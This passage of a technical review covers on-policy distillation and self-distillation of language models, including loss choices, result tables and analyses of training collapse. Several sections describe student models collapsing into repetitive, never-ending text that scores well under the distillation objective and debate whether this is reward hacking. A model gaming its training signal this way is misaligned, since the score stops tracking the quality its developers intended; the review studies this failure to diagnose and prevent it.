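### One token, several tokens or the whole vocabulary

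The score of one sampled token is K1 with its sign flipped, so it is as noisy as K1. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) attributes much of the variance to tokens that have a far higher probability under the student than under the teacher.

A single score also gives no information about the other tokens. Zhang points out that a negative score lowers a token's probability without indicating which token should replace it. When the student samples A in the three-token example, the penalty raises B's logit twice as much as C's, because the student gives B twice the probability. The teacher's probabilities for B and C have no effect until the student samples those tokens.

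Scoring the whole vocabulary solves both problems, because the program can then compute the reverse KL and its gradient exactly at each position. But for a 10,000-token answer and a 130,000-token vocabulary, this requires 1.3 billion teacher probabilities, while scoring only the sampled tokens requires 10,000. Full-vocabulary scoring sped up training in the AlignDistil experiments, and Fu and colleagues cite two reports from 2026 in which it beat the sampled-token version in some settings.

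In top-k scoring, Fu and colleagues take the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens, rescale both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over this set, and minimise the reverse KL between the rescaled distributions. With $k = 2$ in the example, the set is A and B, which have rescaled probabilities of 0.778 and 0.222 under the student and 0.625 and 0.375 under the teacher. C is excluded from the loss, so the loss is zero whenever the student's probabilities for A and B are in a ratio of 5 to 3, even if the student gives C a probability of 0.9.

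The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, either on mathematics alone or on alternating batches of mathematics and ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, with a separate teacher for each. Some runs masked special tokens that the student and teacher split differently. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the success rate on ALFWorld, in per cent.

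| | Mathematics alone | Mathematics, mixed training | ALFWorld, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 | 28.2 | 21.9 |
| Sampled token | 36.4 | 34.8 | 90.6 |
| Sampled token, masked | 40.7 | 36.6 | 93.8 |
| Top-k | 41.7 | 41.7 | 95.3 |
| Top-k, masked | 41.5 | 38.6 | 97.7 |
| Teacher | 56.0 | 56.0 | 95.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 19.8 per cent is relative, from 34.8 to 41.7. On mathematics alone, the sampled-token version scored 5.3 points below top-k, and masking a few special tokens recovered 4.3 of those points. Much of the sampled-token version's apparent weakness in that run therefore came from a tokenisation fault.

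The performance of top-k scoring also depended on other choices. On AIME'24 it scored 17.7 per cent with unrestricted sampling, below the sampled-token version's 20.4. With top-p sampling, which kept the student's answers closer to typical text, it scored 23.6 per cent, above the sampled-token version's 21.6. Training collapsed without the rescaling. Replacing the teacher's top tokens with the student's, plus the sampled token, made little difference in training on mathematics alone, but lowered the mathematics average in mixed training from 41.7 to 28.4 per cent. Fu and colleagues treat this comparison as preliminary.

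The choice of tokens also affects the engineering. In the framework LMSYS describes, the candidate tokens come from the student. The first version pooled the candidates from all positions and had the teacher score the whole pool at every position. With ten candidates at each of 1,000 positions, this could produce 10 million values, though training needed only 10,000. The current version requests only the values needed for training.

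A forward KL can also be computed from the teacher's top tokens. Jin and colleagues found that a student distilled with the reverse KL was much less varied than its teacher, with 6.8 per cent of its tokens coming from positions with an entropy of at least 1, compared with 18.5 per cent for the teacher. The entropy bonus in the reverse KL would prevent this if the student could match the teacher exactly. A student that can't tends to concentrate on the teacher's most likely tokens, because the reverse KL gives little weight to tokens that the student rarely writes. Jin and colleagues therefore keep the sampled-token update at every position and add a forward KL over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens wherever the teacher's entropy is above 0.8. For a 4-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.8 points, and the share of problems solved in at least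 one of eight attempts rose by 5.05 points. The larger second gain suggests that the forward KL mainly preserved different ways of solving a problem.

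## Distillation runs that converge on repetitive text

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the student's behaviour is probable under the teacher. With an ordinary reward model, a policy can often raise its score by writing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The reverse KL has a known minimum of zero, which a student reaches only by matching the teacher. A low value doesn't mean that the teacher's behaviour is good. The lab generally applied the method to students that had already had supervised training in the domain.

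A KL close to zero over whole responses puts a provable limit on how often the student can reach the length limit. For example, if the teacher reaches it in 2.1 per cent of responses and the whole-response KL is at most 0.1, the student can reach it in at most 11 per cent. But over a 3,000-token response, a total KL of 0.1 averages only about 0.00003 per token. Training curves usually show the per-token average, so a value that looks low can correspond to a large difference between whole responses.

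### One success and one collapse

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared three teacher-student pairs on mathematics. In two of them, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its teachers, JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, had both been trained from that same model with reinforcement learning. Both pairs used the harder problems in the DeepMath-103K dataset, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. In the third pair, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no chat training, on prompts from OpenThoughts3 with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Each run lasted 100 rounds of 256 answers and scored only the sampled tokens.

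The table gives results for the first and third pairs on the 90 problems of AIME24–26, three years of a mathematics competition.

| | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Hit the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
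| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The loss and the average advantage settled as smoothly in the collapsed run as in the successful one, so neither curve would have revealed the collapse. Accuracy also rose, which shows that the student had learned some mathematics even though it had almost stopped finishing its answers. Since only 0.6 per cent of the final answers ended before the limit, at least 4.8 of the 5.4 points must come from answers that reached it.

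### How a loop gets a high score

Repetitive text already scored high before training began. Cui and colleagues ranked the initial students' responses by average advantage per token and divided them into ten equal groups. With the JustRL teacher, responses in the higher groups were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, accuracy was close to zero in every group, and responses in the higher groups were longer and more repetitive. One response in the top group repeated "T 10" 2,043 times until it reached the length limit.

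A teacher can score repetitive text highly because, like the wrong answer about the ice cubes, it is predictable from what came before. Suppose the student starts a loop with probability 0.01 and the teacher would do so with probability 0.0001. The token that starts the loop has an advantage of −4.6. Once the loop is under way, both models give each repeated token a probability of 0.999, so the other 8,000 or so tokens have an advantage of zero. The average over the response is −0.0006. A coherent answer with an average advantage of −0.1 per token ranks far below the loop, even though the teacher would generate this particular loop only about once in 30 million answers.

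A high advantage in this ranking therefore means that the two models agree, not that the text is good or that the teacher often writes it. Fu and colleagues describe a similar case, where the student repeats itself and the teacher keeps giving the repeated tokens high probability. They also found that the gaps between the two models' log-likelihoods vary more late in long answers. They suspect that sharply peaked teacher distributions make this worse, because a modest mismatch then produces a large log-ratio.

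These runs average the loss in a way that weakens the one useful penalty, which is on the token that starts a loop. Cui and colleagues average over the tokens in each response, then over responses, so that long and short responses count equally. The penalty on the token that starts an 8,000-token loop therefore has an eighth of the weight it would have in a 1,000-token response.

### Masking and a supervised warm-up

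If training on runaway answers sustains the collapse, leaving them out should help. Cui and colleagues set the loss to zero on answers that were truncated or had failed, and kept the teacher, prompts and optimiser settings unchanged. The masked run followed the original at first and then recovered, although only about 10 per cent of the sampled answers contributed to the loss. Average accuracy over the competition sets AMC23 and AIME24–26 rose from 10.16 to 13.24 per cent.

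With larger teachers, masking added 0.51 points (Qwen3-8B) and 2.58 points (Qwen3-30B-A3B). The samples are small, with 30 problems per AIME set and four answers per problem, so one answer changes a set's score by 0.83 points. The declines on two sets with the 8B teacher total three answers.

Starting from a student that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning prevented the collapse completely and gave the best average, 16.38 per cent. This student was also better at mathematics from the start, so avoiding repetition does not explain all of the 6.22-point lead over the original run. The result is consistent with Thinking Machines Lab's practice of distilling into students that already produce text similar to the teacher's.

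### Two ways to end an answer

A rival explanation is that the student and teacher end their answers with different tokens. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, studied the same teacher and student on different prompts. The base student uses an end-of-text token, while the teacher normally uses a chat marker that closes the turn. When the student stops, the teacher gives the end-of-text token a low probability, and the update makes stopping less likely. The student has little chance to learn the teacher's marker instead, because it gives that marker a probability of about $10^{-11}$ and so practically never samples it.

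Suppose the student stops with probability 0.8. The teacher gives the student's end token a probability of 0.001 and its own end token 0.85. If the program scores each token separately, the student's end token has an advantage of −6.7, although the teacher is more likely than the student to stop at that point. If the program instead sums each model's probabilities for all end tokens and treats them as one action, the advantage is 0.06.

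In Yang and colleagues' runs, the student's probability for its own end token at the end of an answer fell from roughly 0.8 to almost zero, and answers grew until they reached the length limit. Letting the sampler stop on either the student's or the teacher's end token barely helped, because the loss still penalised the student's. Treating the two tokens as one in the loss brought answer lengths much closer to the teacher's in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models. The configuration files for the Gemma teacher and student listed the same end tokens, but the two models tended to use different ones, so comparing configuration files is not enough to find the fault.

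The warm-up result fits this explanation, since fine-tuning on finished chat answers probably teaches a student the teacher's marker. The masking result fits it less well, because the masked run recovered even though finished answers still contain a penalised end token. The end token also doesn't readily explain the ranking of the initial responses, because a penalty of 10 on one token lowers the average of a 1,180-token answer by less than 0.01. Cui and colleagues report no run with merged end tokens, which would show how much of the collapse remains after merging.

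Some runs still collapse. When Yang and colleagues distilled the final K2-Horizon-7B model into its own checkpoint from the end of pretraining, the student almost never ended its answers late in training, even with merged tokens. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) describe answers abruptly growing longer, after which truncated answers dominate the training data. They attribute this to an objective that implicitly favours long, repetitive text, and report a 7.2 per cent average improvement from adding a penalty for diverging from a reference model and mixing in other training text.

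*SimpleOPD* (2026) reports rising length, truncation and repetition in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so the problem is not limited to small students. Remedies do not transfer reliably between setups. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that a penalty towards a reference model nearly eliminated truncation in one of the *SimpleOPD* settings, but that the same coefficient had no visible effect in its own runs, which used a full-vocabulary loss.

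### Is it reward hacking?

Cui and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, meaning that training raises a score that no longer tracks quality. Apart from the smooth curves, their main evidence is a measure they call the selection gap. They took the 10% of initial responses with the highest average advantage and the 10% with the lowest, and measured how training changed the student's negative log-likelihood of each group. The gap is the change for the low-advantage group minus the change for the high-advantage group. It grew to 0.07 in the JustRL pair and to about 26 in the Qwen3-4B pair.

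The larger gap shows that the student came to favour the high-scoring responses, but not why. Many of those responses are long and repetitive, so a student that had become repetitive for another reason, such as the loss of its end token, would also assign them much higher likelihood than the rest.

The update rule itself does not reward finding a loop. With a discount of zero, the token that starts the loop receives only its own score of −4.6, and the agreement on later tokens does not raise it. Cui and colleagues suggest that high-scoring responses become more likely because training suppresses them less than others. This can happen in a finite batch, but a score shared by all possible tokens at a position has no effect on average.

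Each training step lowers the KL at the positions the student currently visits and treats those positions as fixed. If the answers grow longer, a larger share of those positions fall inside loops of repeated text, where the student and teacher already agree. The logged average KL can then fall even if the student is no closer to the teacher at the start of an answer, where it works through the mathematics.

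A discount of zero also weakens the incentive to stop. If continuing leads to 1,000 more tokens with a KL of 0.01 each, the exact gradient for the whole response adds a penalty of 10 to continuing and none to stopping. Yang and colleagues point out that the token-level update omits this penalty, and suggest that this contributes to the early growth in length that remains after they merge the end tokens.

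Even the exact objective might not keep a weak student from producing degenerate text. Taken at face value, truncation rates of 99.4 and 2.1 per cent imply a whole-response KL of at least 3.8. A student that finishes its answers but has a KL of 0.01 per token from the teacher has a total KL of about 31 over 3,090 tokens. If it can't get closer to the teacher, it could in principle lower its total KL by looping or by stopping at once. That would be hacking in the full sense, because the degenerate text would score better under the objective.

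"Reward hacking" therefore reasonably describes the outcome, but incomplete optimisation on the student's own prefixes, together with the end-token fault, better explains how these runs reached it. The "unhackable" claim holds only when the whole-response KL is close to zero, which a small student may be unable to reach.

### More correct answers, but no new problems solved

Cui and colleagues also tested whether the two successful runs taught the student to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They sampled 256 answers to each of the 90 AIME problems from the student before training and again after. The trained student was clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the gap closed as the number of attempts grew. For problems that only the trained student had solved, they sampled another 768 answers from the initial student and checked solutions by hand.

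By this count, the initial student could solve 73 problems. The trained students solved 65 with the JustRL teacher and 63 with DeepScaleR, all of which the initial student could already solve. But distillation raised the success rate on 90.6 per cent of the already solvable problems with JustRL and on 84.4 per cent with DeepScaleR. It mostly made the student much more likely to produce correct answers that it already produced occasionally.

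The drop from 73 to 65 and 63 is weak evidence that training lost abilities. Only the initial student received extra samples, and the manual check could only raise its total and lower those of the trained students. Cui and colleagues say that the difference overstates the true gap. Both teachers were also produced by reinforcement learning on the student's starting model, so they may have had little new knowledge to pass on. The audit does not show what a student could learn from a teacher with a different background.

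If on-policy distillation mainly makes existing answers more frequent, it should do little on problems the student always fails. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Correcting or Continuing?*, 2026) restricted training to problems the student currently failed, using five distillation methods with Qwen3 and Phi-4 models. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations while the training KL kept falling. The same pipeline raised accuracy by 4.6 points when training did not concentrate on failures.

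### Stopping where the models agree

Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, propose cutting answers off once the KL has stayed low for some time. They argue that after an early error or the start of a loop, the teacher mostly continues the damaged text and offers little correction. More than 60 per cent of sampled student answers contained an extended stretch of low KL. Gradients from tokens before that stretch aligned much better with the overall change in the weights during training than gradients from tokens in or after it.

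The KAT method averages the KL over a sliding window of 64 tokens. When four windows in a row are below a threshold, it stops the answer and discards everything from the start of the first of those windows. The threshold adapts to recent answers. At the main setting, it is the 70th percentile of the lowest window average from each answer, so about 70 per cent of those answers had at least one window below it.

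Qwen3-8B was the teacher for two base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 30.27 per cent with ordinary on-policy distillation and 31.08 per cent with KAT, a gain of 0.8 points. The 2.66 per cent improvement in the abstract is the relative gain. KAT also reduced the average length of training answers from 1,480 to 596 tokens and the larger student's training time from 26 to 11 GPU hours.

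The saving in compute is better established than the diagnosis. Stopping at random positions raised the smaller student's accuracy from 18.98 to 19.73 per cent, compared with 20.14 for KAT, so much of the gain came from shorter answers. Random stopping lowered the larger student's accuracy from 41.56 to 40.62 per cent, while KAT raised it to 42.01. KAT also does not check whether an answer is right. A long stretch of low KL can mean that both models are following a corrupted text, or that the student is solving the problem exactly as the teacher would.

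### Adding a grade for the answer

A verifier can distinguish these cases, at least once the answer is complete. Fu and colleagues, who also describe their repetition cases as reward hacking, suggest combining distillation with verifiable rewards. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, OPDVR, that uses the verifier's grade to decide which token advantages to keep. It sets negative advantages to zero in correct answers and positive advantages to zero in wrong ones.

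In the earlier three-token example, the teacher gave A, B and C advantages of −0.336, 0.405 and 0.693. The method reinforces only B and C if the answer is correct, and penalises only A if it is wrong. It therefore never penalises a correct answer for tokens on which the student was more confident than the teacher. The developers report better results than plain distillation on six reasoning benchmarks, both with the method alone and combined with GRPO.

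The grade affects which advantages are kept, but not their size. The log-ratio is close to zero inside a loop, so the repeated tokens receive almost no penalty even in a wrong answer. The same is true of the wrong final answer about the ice cubes. An outcome reward added as a separate term does penalize these tokens, because it gives every token of a failed answer the same negative advantage.

That sum requires a balance between the two signals. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes a run on arithmetic word problems in which the outcome gradient was about 10,000 times as large as the teacher's. The verifier checked only the final number, so the model learned to keep re-checking a correct result, answers grew longer and the reward fell to 0.072. A method that rescales the teacher's gradient, among other changes, reached 0.822. In the collapsed Qwen3-4B run, the evaluation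 counted some answers as correct although they never stopped. Training with that grader as the reward would reinforce such answers, so a developer who wants finished answers has to grade whether they finish.

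## One model with and without extra context

A grade can also reach the student through the teacher's prompt. If that prompt contains a correct solution or the error message from an attempt, the teacher doesn't need to be a stronger model. In self-distillation, one model scores the same response twice, once with only the question $x$ and once with both $x$ and extra context $c$. Researchers call this context privileged information because the model will not have it after training. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) studied the idea before large language models existed and found in simulations that privileged information does not always help, even when it is relevant to the answer.

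The model without the context is the trained model, and the model with it is the reference. Papers on self-distillation usually reverse the sign of the log-ratio, and *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) calls the result the gap:

$$g_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\ell_t.$$

It is positive where the context makes a token more probable.

### SDPO, step by step

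Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). Each training step runs as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The program grades them. For code, it also collects the error output, such as a division by zero and the input that caused it.
3. For each answer, the program builds a second prompt from the question, a correct answer from the same group (or the error output if there is none) and an instruction to solve the question correctly. It then appends the original answer as the model's reply.
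4. One forward pass over this text gives the log-likelihoods with context. The model generates nothing new.
5. A gradient step lowers the reverse KL from the model without the context to the model with it. A stop-gradient on the second model keeps it from drifting towards the first and ignoring the feedback.

In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The gaps are close to zero except at the few tokens where the range has to change.

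The update is the policy gradient of on-policy distillation, with the gap as the advantage. SDPO computes it for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, plus a term for the rest. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can still learn from a group in which every answer fails, because it uses the error messages.

On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for GRPO. Averaging the gaps over each answer, so that all its tokens got the same advantage, also beat GRPO, so part of the gain came from the feedback rather than from assigning credit to individual tokens. Training eventually diverged when the teacher always had the student's latest weights, but worked when the teacher was a frozen or slowly updated copy of the student.

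### What each method reveals

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). Two other methods, SRPO and ORSD, keep GRPO's outcome advantage. SRPO comes from *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026), and ORSD comes from *Using Experience Twice* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

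| | Extra context | Role of the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | A correct answer from the same group, or error output | Only selects the context |
| OPSD | The dataset's reference solution | None |
| SDFT | An expert demonstration | None |
| SRPO | As in SDPO, for wrong answers | GRPO trains on the correct answers |
| ORSD | Criteria written by the model itself | GRPO advantage, plus 0.01 times the gap |

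SDFT minimises the reverse KL, using a running average of the student's weights as the teacher. OPSD minimises a forward KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of the student's text. Zhao and colleagues found that a few stylistic tokens had much larger divergences than mathematical tokens, so they cap each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss. They also describe a version that uses the sampled token's gap as its advantage.

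### What the gap measures

Suppose a single joint distribution $P$ covers both contexts and responses. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\sum_t g_t = \log \frac{P(y \mid x, c)}{P(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(c \mid x, y)}{P(c \mid x)}.$$

Each token's gap $g_t$ is the change in the log-probability of the context that results from adding token $y_t$ to the text before it. The sum of these gaps is the change that results from the whole response.

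If the context were only a statement that the answer is correct, the gap for each token would be the change that token makes to the log-probability of success, which is a sensible form of credit. A worked solution is far more specific, so a token can be evidence for that solution without improving the answer.

Suppose a model must find, with proof, the largest number that divides $n^3 - n$ for every whole number $n$, and the hint is the answer, 6. Without the hint, the model factors the expression in 80 per cent of its responses, whatever it concludes, and concludes 6 in 20 per cent of them. The hint "6" also has a probability of 0.2 before the response begins.

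| Text in the response | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n^3 - n = (n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "so the answer is 6" | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.59 |

The proof depends on the factoring step, which gives three consecutive numbers, one of them a multiple of 3 and at least one even. That step scores zero because it is equally likely with any hint. The conclusion scores 1.59 because it raises the probability of the hint from 0.2 to 0.98. A response that replaced the factoring with a false claim, such as "every cube is even", would get the same total as long as the hint did not change that claim's probability.

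Giving the teacher a full solution as context can penalise a valid step. If the reference proof uses the remainders of $n$ on division by 6, the teacher might give the factoring step a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.8, which makes its gap −2.08. SDPO can also reward tokens regardless of what they contribute, because its template uses an already correct attempt as its own reference solution. A teacher that copies this solution gives each token a probability close to 1, so the gap approaches $-\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is largest for the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

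A language model only approximates a joint distribution. It computes $P(y \mid x, c)$ from a prompt in which the context comes first and $P(c \mid x, y)$ from one in which it comes last, and training does not force the two to be consistent. The wording around the context can also change the sign of the gap. If the feedback describes the response being scored, Bayes' rule gives a token that causes a division-by-zero error a positive gap, because that error is more likely after code that divides by zero. SDPO's template instead presents the response as a new attempt after an earlier failure, which should avoid the error, so the faulty token should get a negative gap.

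### What a student without the hint can learn

After training, the student has to generate tokens without the hint. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that under the forward KL, the best student matches the teacher's distribution averaged over all the contexts consistent with what the student sees. Suppose the hint is 6 for half of the questions and 3 for the other half, the student cannot tell the two halves apart, and the teacher copies the hint. The best student then writes each number half the time, and a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, remains at that token however long training lasts. This remaining divergence is the mutual information between the hint and the teacher's token.

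*PAST* (2026) gives an example in which forward-KL distillation from a perfect teacher leaves the student unchanged. A response is a string of bits and is correct if they are all equal. The student picks each bit at random, so with ten bits it succeeds on average once in 512 tries. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's response and writes that bit at every position, so it always succeeds. But the student's earlier bits are independent of the last one, so averaged over the last bit's two possible values, the teacher's next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just like the student's.

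The student can still pick up habits that come from having the hint, such as stating a result without deriving it. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) therefore ranks contexts as riskier the more they presuppose the solution.

### Tests against correctness

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) examined the gap at the places where students made errors. Adding a reference solution as context barely changed the teacher's probabilities there, and on one group of problems a Qwen teacher gave the wrong token more probability than it did without the solution. Averaging the gap over whole answers did not separate correct answers from incorrect ones either. A critique of the student's answer had a stronger effect, lowering the log-likelihood of the wrong token by up to 0.42 on average.

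A solution helps a model recover from an error. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model continuing from failed partial answers reached the correct result in 77 per cent of cases with the solution in its prompt, 37 per cent without it and 32 per cent with an unrelated one. But *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that teachers with the solution recognised only 13.0 to 25.5 per cent of faulty partial answers as faulty. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, they recognised more without it. These rates are somewhat too low because the 3 to 21 per cent of replies that the program could not parse counted as wrong. A model can evidently use a solution to reach the right answer without finding the mistake, and the log-likelihood gap at the mistake then provides no correction.

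The gap can be informative. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) compared the average gap on correct and incorrect answers for seven kinds of context. After 50 training steps, the difference between the two averages was much smaller for five of them, but about three quarters of it remained with a full reasoning trace. The teacher lowered the average likelihood of both correct and incorrect answers, so, as in on-policy distillation, a negative gap alone does not indicate an error.

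Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, tested whether OPSD needs the solution. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first, in thinking mode. In OPSD's published results, the teacher was in thinking mode and the student was not, so they differed in more than access to the solution. The team varied both the mode and access to the solution, and measured the student's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with its thinking mode off. Qwen3-8B scored 19.3 per cent before training.

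| Context in the teacher's prompt | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher not in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's own solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The gains came from the thinking mode, and the solution added nothing. This fits the Bayes reading, because every difference between the two prompts is part of the context, so if one prompt switches thinking mode on, the gap favours text typical of thinking mode. The trained students often wrote an end-of-thinking marker without opening a thinking block, in up to 69.9 per cent of answers. With the student's thinking mode on, as in OPSD's main results, all versions gained about equally, and models larger than 1.7 billion parameters gained only 0.8 to 2.2 points.

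The original SDPO experiment trained and tested on the same 131 programming problems, holding out only some of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. GRPO improved three models by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO made them worse by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points. On the training problems, SDPO's gains did carry over to unseen test cases, so the original result was reproducible, but it measured improvement on problems the models had trained on.

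They also compared each method's gradient with the policy gradient on unseen problems. Self-distillation gradients were nearly identical across random seeds, but all 24 OPSD variants on Qwen3 models pointed away from the policy gradient, with cosine similarities between −0.205 and −0.067. The comparison covers only a small first step. The OPSD runs with a thinking teacher also had negative similarities but ended up performing far better than the starting model, so the sign of the similarity does not predict the result of a full run.

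Error messages in the teacher's prompt do not always help. In a test on GPU code, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) measured a score of 26.3 per cent with execution feedback in the prompt and 30.4 per cent without it. Scores with feedback ranged from 18.8 to 35.6 per cent over three seeds, but were lower than those without feedback on every seed.

### Shorter and more confident reasoning

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how hints change a model's reasoning. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 problems it usually failed, and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

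| Context | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Giving the model a full solution made words of doubt rarer even as a share of tokens, from 1.4 to 0.5 per cent. If the teacher's probabilities on the student's text shift by the same factor, these words have an average log-probability gap of about −1.1. Under the Bayesian interpretation, "wait" is evidence that the writer does not have the solution, so it gets a low score even when the student is about to notice a real mistake.

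SDPO training on about 14,000 mathematics problems, with a full solution as the context, lowered this model's accuracy on AIME24 by about 40 per cent, while GRPO raised it from 54.7 to 56.0 per cent. Leaving the reasoning out of the solution made the drop smaller, but accuracy still ended below its starting point. To test the cause, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Answers again became shorter and less accurate, but the decline was smaller than under SDPO. Suppressing doubt therefore explains at least part of the drop in accuracy.

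Hübotter and colleagues regard shorter answers as a benefit. On chemistry questions, SDPO's answers were up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's and more often correct. In one example, GRPO's answer had 5,549 tokens, contained "Wait" 25 times and was wrong, while SDPO's had 764 tokens and was right. Kim and colleagues accept these results but attribute them to the narrow range of problems, since the chemistry set has only six main types of question and LiveCodeBench repeats the same 131 problems. When they trained Qwen3-8B on subsets of the mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with up to 128 problems but fell behind GRPO with 512. On unseen competitions, SDPO did worse than the model before this training at every subset size.

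Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar pattern between subjects. After training on one of four sciences, SDPO's average accuracy in the other domains fell by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO's rose slightly. Hübotter and colleagues' own check was more favourable, with SDPO averaging 42.4 per cent on four tests of general abilities after training on code, compared with 41.8 for GRPO and 43.5 for the original model. Those tests mostly measure instruction following and broad knowledge, so both results can be true.

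One proposed remedy is to move the student only part of the way toward the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) replaces SDFT's target, which is the teacher's distribution at every token, with an intermediate distribution that carries less information from the demonstration.

### Adding the gap to the outcome advantage

ORSD keeps the outcome reward in charge. For each task, the model makes eight attempts, for example at finding and buying a product in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The same model then reads all eight and writes four candidate rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as checking that the price is below 30 dollars before buying. It does not see the rewards, so that the criteria cannot simply restate them. A frozen verifier scores every attempt on every criterion, and the program selects the rubric whose scores correlate best with the rewards. It then computes the gap for each token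 with and without that rubric and sets

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha\, g_{i,t}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01.$$

If four of the eight attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the GRPO advantage is 0.94 for the successes and −0.94 for the failures. A token that the rubric makes 7.4 times as probable has a gap of 2, which adds only 0.02 to its advantage, so a misleading gap can hardly change the advantage's sign. Since $g_t = -\ell_t$, the extra term is the token-level KL penalty of RLHF with β = 0.01, except that the reference model is the current model with the rubric in its prompt.

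| Success rate | GRPO | ORSD |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4% | 63.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 77.1% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | 74.1% | 77.4% |

The table compares runs with the same number of attempts. Wu and colleagues also quote published results for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, where OPSD alone reached 9.3 per cent and GRPO with an added OPSD loss reached 38.3 per cent. Those runs used a different evaluation protocol, but their scores are far below GRPO's 55.4 per cent, which suggests that a large weight on the gap hurts performance in this setting.

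Choosing a random rubric from the four candidates gave 59.6 and 69.9 per cent on WebShop, so the selection accounts for a good part of the gain. But the correlation only tests whether a rubric ranks whole attempts correctly, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that credit is assigned correctly within an attempt. Their main ablations also don't test a rubric from an unrelated task, although a similar control revealed the role of thinking mode in OPSD.

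SDPO can use the outcome in the same way. Hübotter and colleagues mixed 90 per cent of GRPO's advantage with 10 per cent of SDPO's. The mixture did much better than SDPO alone on Qwen3-0.6B, whose feedback-based scores are less reliable, and slightly worse on Qwen3-8B.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen model to score the correct answer given the agent's text so far, before and after each tool call. Bayes' rule relates this to scoring the agent's tokens given the answer. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-likelihood per answer token after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The next call receives a credit of $\log(d_k / d_{k+1})$. Lowering $d$ from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a credit of 0.69, while lowering it from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02. The sum of these credits depends only on the first and last values of $d$, so redundant searches cannot raise it. TRACE averages the credits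 over the next few calls and adds the result to GRPO's advantage.

Because the answer is now the text being scored, the agent's style affects the credit only if it makes the answer easier to predict. On the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, TRACE raised Qwen3-4B's score from 7.2 to 35.6 per cent. The lower score is for the untrained model, so the gain reflects both the outcome reward and the credit for each call.

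## Choosing pretraining tokens by the ratio

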